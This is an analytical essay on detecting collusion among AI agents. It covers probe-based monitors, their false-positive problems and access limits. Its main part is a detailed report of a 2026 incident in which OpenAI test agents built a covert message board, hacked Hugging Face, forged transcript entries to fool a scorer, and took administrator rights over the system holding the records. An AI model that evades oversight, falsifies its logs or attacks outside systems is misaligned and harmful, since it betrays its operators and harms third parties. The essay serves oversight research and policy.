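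In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all using the same small model, the AUROC was between 0.917 and 1. The 0.917 came from only two exchanges, each repeated under four conditions. The monitor examined only the scheduled exchanges between cartel members, 10 or 20 of them in the largest auctions, so it didn't have to find the cartel among the other bidders. A platform that didn't know who was in the cartel might have to examine as many as 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs in an auction with 100 bidders.

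The comparison with a matched run separated the cases perfectly at every size, while the unusual-state check scored between 0.5 and 0.67. In these larger auctions, the useful evidence came from rerunning the receiver's decision, which requires a copy of the receiver and control over its inputs.

### Who can examine the models?

A company that runs all the agents in a group can record their activations if it uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The provider of a closed model can do the same for the agents it hosts, but its customers can't.

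In a marketplace, the agents suspected of colluding may belong to competing companies. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, calls the NARCBench approach infeasible in this setting because no organisation can look inside another's models. Each company could examine its own agent, but Reid and colleagues observe that a company usually profits when its agent colludes. They conclude that the marketplace's rules must require every company to run these checks.

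A marketplace might ask each company for one probe score per agent, since Peak Suspicion and Deception Split don't need the full activations. But a probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, so the companies would need separate probes and a way to put the scores on a common scale. They could also report false scores. Reid and colleagues propose that companies cryptographically sign the records of their agents' actions, but a signature commits a company to a record without proving that the record is true. An independent party would have to run or check the probes.

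Outside auditors seldom have access to a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to activations and weights as highly limited and says access to leading systems depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators can often only query a model and examine its outputs. Companies worry that wider access could expose trade secrets and private data.

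They may be able to protect some of these and still allow a useful audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model an auditor could examine. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. Deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lies missing from the training data. Detecting collusion between several models may require more access, but a company could begin by offering one layer.

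### From a score to an accusation

On the six tasks other than blackjack, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 with Llama, but it detected only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-positive rate. If one group in a hundred colluded, nearly three-quarters of the groups flagged at that threshold would be innocent.

Even that 1% is uncertain. Those tasks included only 36 honest runs, so a single false positive would put the rate near 3%. Blackjack had 20 honest games, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 14%. Thresholds also don't transfer reliably between tasks. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a threshold set for 1% false positives on committee discussions produced 2.5% on code review, and one set on code review produced 4% on committee discussions.

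More observations would help, as they do for EDGAR. HELIOS includes a method that multiplies likelihood ratios round by round and raises an alarm when the product passes a threshold. If the agents are honest and the model of honest behaviour is correct, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the monitor checks. Rose and colleagues left large-scale tests of this method to future work. More rounds wouldn't correct a probe that responds to the instruction to collude rather than to collusion itself, because an agent that received the instruction and refused would look suspicious in every round.

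A high group score doesn't show which members are colluding. Deception Split assumes that there are two colluders, so if there are three, it classifies one of them as honest. The later study used a method that didn't require the number of colluders and identified them exactly, but in that study's scenarios the colluders were also the agents with the secret instruction.

A probe also doesn't reveal the convention. The panel in the Fantoni–Nunes case wanted to know what the signal was, and the accused could at least dispute the angle of a card. An agent's operator would need access to the probe and its training data to dispute a finding based on a position in a 5,120-dimensional space.

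A probe's score is better used to decide which agents to investigate. After a probe flags a blackjack pair, for instance, an investigator could replay the partner's decision with a complaint about the weather, then with a cheerful remark about the dealer. If the partner repeatedly sits out after the complaint and bets $150 after the cheerful remark, the investigator has found part of the code.

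## The agents' message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI wrote to each other in abbreviated English, in a place where nobody was looking for messages. This was nearly the opposite of the blackjack players' method, which hid a code in table talk that everyone could read. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

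METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents wrote. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a particular weakness in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

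Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. While looking for a way around them, agents noticed each other's activity in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

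The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that would prove success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't earned. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model classified the agents, and METR had no time to check the results in detail. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive.

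OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the scorer the agents were trying to fool did not exist. They could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

### Could a person read the board?

The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that posted it wanted ideas because the program it had to attack never used the output of the faulty component. Someone who knew the task could work that out, but METR found such messages difficult to understand in isolation. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

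This is a problem for bridge's new-partner test, which determines what a pair has to disclose. Every agent that discovered the board was a new partner, so under the test much of the shorthand needed no explanation, even though human supervisors would have struggled with it. When the test is applied to AI agents, the competent stranger should be a person, or at least a different model that knows only what the supervisors know.

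The agents also developed a vocabulary. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer by an illegitimate route, and a scorer "causal" if it would check how an agent got its answer. They began their messages with "zz", which METR believes they did to put the messages at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order. The prefix also helped the investigators, who could search for it to separate 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, from about 19 million others.

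The agents on the board developed a convention of using mailboxes without agreeing on it. An agent created and announced a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and a few agents working on the same task began to leave messages there. Later, an agent inspected someone else's new inbox, reasoned that it would be easier to search than the main board, and made its own. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. In Lewis's terms, a mailbox is worth having only if others expect to use it, which may be why the first one failed.

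Other norms governed shared work. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular job. Agents often obeyed these rules, but not always sensibly. One announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

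A few agents became coordinators, and one of them sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One volunteer received the reply "YES_if_you_accept_permadeath". An audit like Colosseum's, which looks for a group whose members do better than outsiders, could mistake these volunteers for the group's victims because they did worse for its sake.

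### Who knew about the channel

OpenAI's technical report shows that some of its staff had seen agents using message boards well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using a board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
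| 5–6 July | Responders investigated an outage, but their leaders did not grasp that the board existed or mattered | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

Agents built the new board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, before the last of these alerts. In May and June, people who knew about the channel either didn't see its importance or didn't make it clear to those who could act. In July, OpenAI apparently didn't know that the channel had returned, so neither failure was in reading the messages.

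Bridge directors have a simpler task, because Law 73 lets them stop partners from passing notes even if they haven't read the notes. OpenAI is writing a comparable rule. It plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents one of the triggers for escalating an incident, whatever the agents discuss.

Closing a single channel isn't enough to stop agents from communicating. The agents replaced the board two days after OpenAI erased it, and METR found that they also communicated in several other places. OpenAI reviewed one training run for the research model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. It believes the behaviour came from training in which agents learned to collaborate through an approved tool. If so, teaching agents to work together also makes them more likely to look for ways to do so when they shouldn't.

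OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the reasoning was often explicit. For example, one agent that found the board called it "a covert mailbox among agents". But OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so a new incident would be a better test.

No agent informed a person. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, or that they had nobody to tell. Operators can't rely on agents to report what they find, but they could at least give them an obvious way to do it.

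### The limits of the investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. They couldn't run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

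OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

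The evidence improved over the three visits. OpenAI estimated that the first 285 or so transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a particular agent.

Three people could not read all this material, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change. METR saw no evidence that it had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A bridge tribunal would not ask a teammate of the accused pair to summarise the hands.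 Having another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

### When the transcript is false

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had faked to show one command running when something else had happened. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents wanted to make it look as if they had earned an answer, and in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Some agents also tried to rewrite earlier entries, but METR found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

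An early search for deception missed the false entries, and the later search that found the 96 cases missed others. Better falsifications would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. However, OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be correct if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI did not observe the cases METR found.

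A few false entries can reverse a test's result, because every test based on records depends on the records being true. EDGAR counts the plays that a website has stored, and Denamganaï's test replays logged prompts. In the earlier example, 300 right guesses and 200 wrong ones multiplied the odds of guilt by about 24,000. If the pair could change 50 of the right guesses to wrong ones, a tenth of the record, the same calculation would divide the odds by about 27,000, which would be strong evidence of innocence.

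Bridge players don't have this opportunity, because the organisers keep the official record of the deal and the play. Experts for Fantoni and Nunes could argue about the angle of a card in a video, but the players couldn't change how they had placed it.

An operator can copy this arrangement by sending its logs to a system that the agents can't reach, but it has to assume that capable agents will try to reach that system. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board for the investigation, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but could not rule that out.

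A second, independent record would make falsification easier to detect. The agents' written reasoning partly served as one here, because they described their experiments as they ran them. METR looked for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, but investigators can't count on that in future incidents.

### Holding the operator responsible

A bridge tribunal suspends the people who cheated. OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July and restricted access to it. But as with pricing agents, penalising the operator is more likely to prevent the next offence than withdrawing the model.

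The operator also controlled many of the conditions that made the attack possible. OpenAI had tested the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later ran a new evaluation with the instructions and software from its public products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The company has promised to strengthen isolation and to monitor its models' reasoning wherever they have access to tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

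California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings in May and June appear to support that claim. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The reply doesn't address the complaint about what OpenAI did with its own warnings, though it may be true of the problem in general.

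The suit is also about disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had made only 27 public. California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the model access that METR used in six days. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the profits probably matter more than the penalties.

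The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that broke into outside organisations, after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, summarising a Euronews report). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report of 4 December that formal cases could open that month or slip into January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

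The size of a useful fine depends on different things for an operator than for a bridge cheat. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack, and its own systems were among the targets. What an operator gains by being careless is the cost of the precautions it avoids. Suppose that better monitoring costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%, and that the authorities learn of half of all incidents. A fine of *F* then makes the monitoring worth paying for if

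(0.10 − 0.02) × 0.5 × *F* > $2 million, or *F* > $50 million.

If the authorities learned of every incident, a $25 million fine would be enough. But they often depend on the operator to tell them, and an operator won't want to if every report brings a fine. In bridge, players under suspicion don't keep the official record or decide which deals the tribunal may see. OpenAI, now a defendant, kept the transcripts and set the dates that outside investigators could examine. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring operators to report any unsanctioned channel they discover, and by penalising them far more for concealing one than for reporting it.
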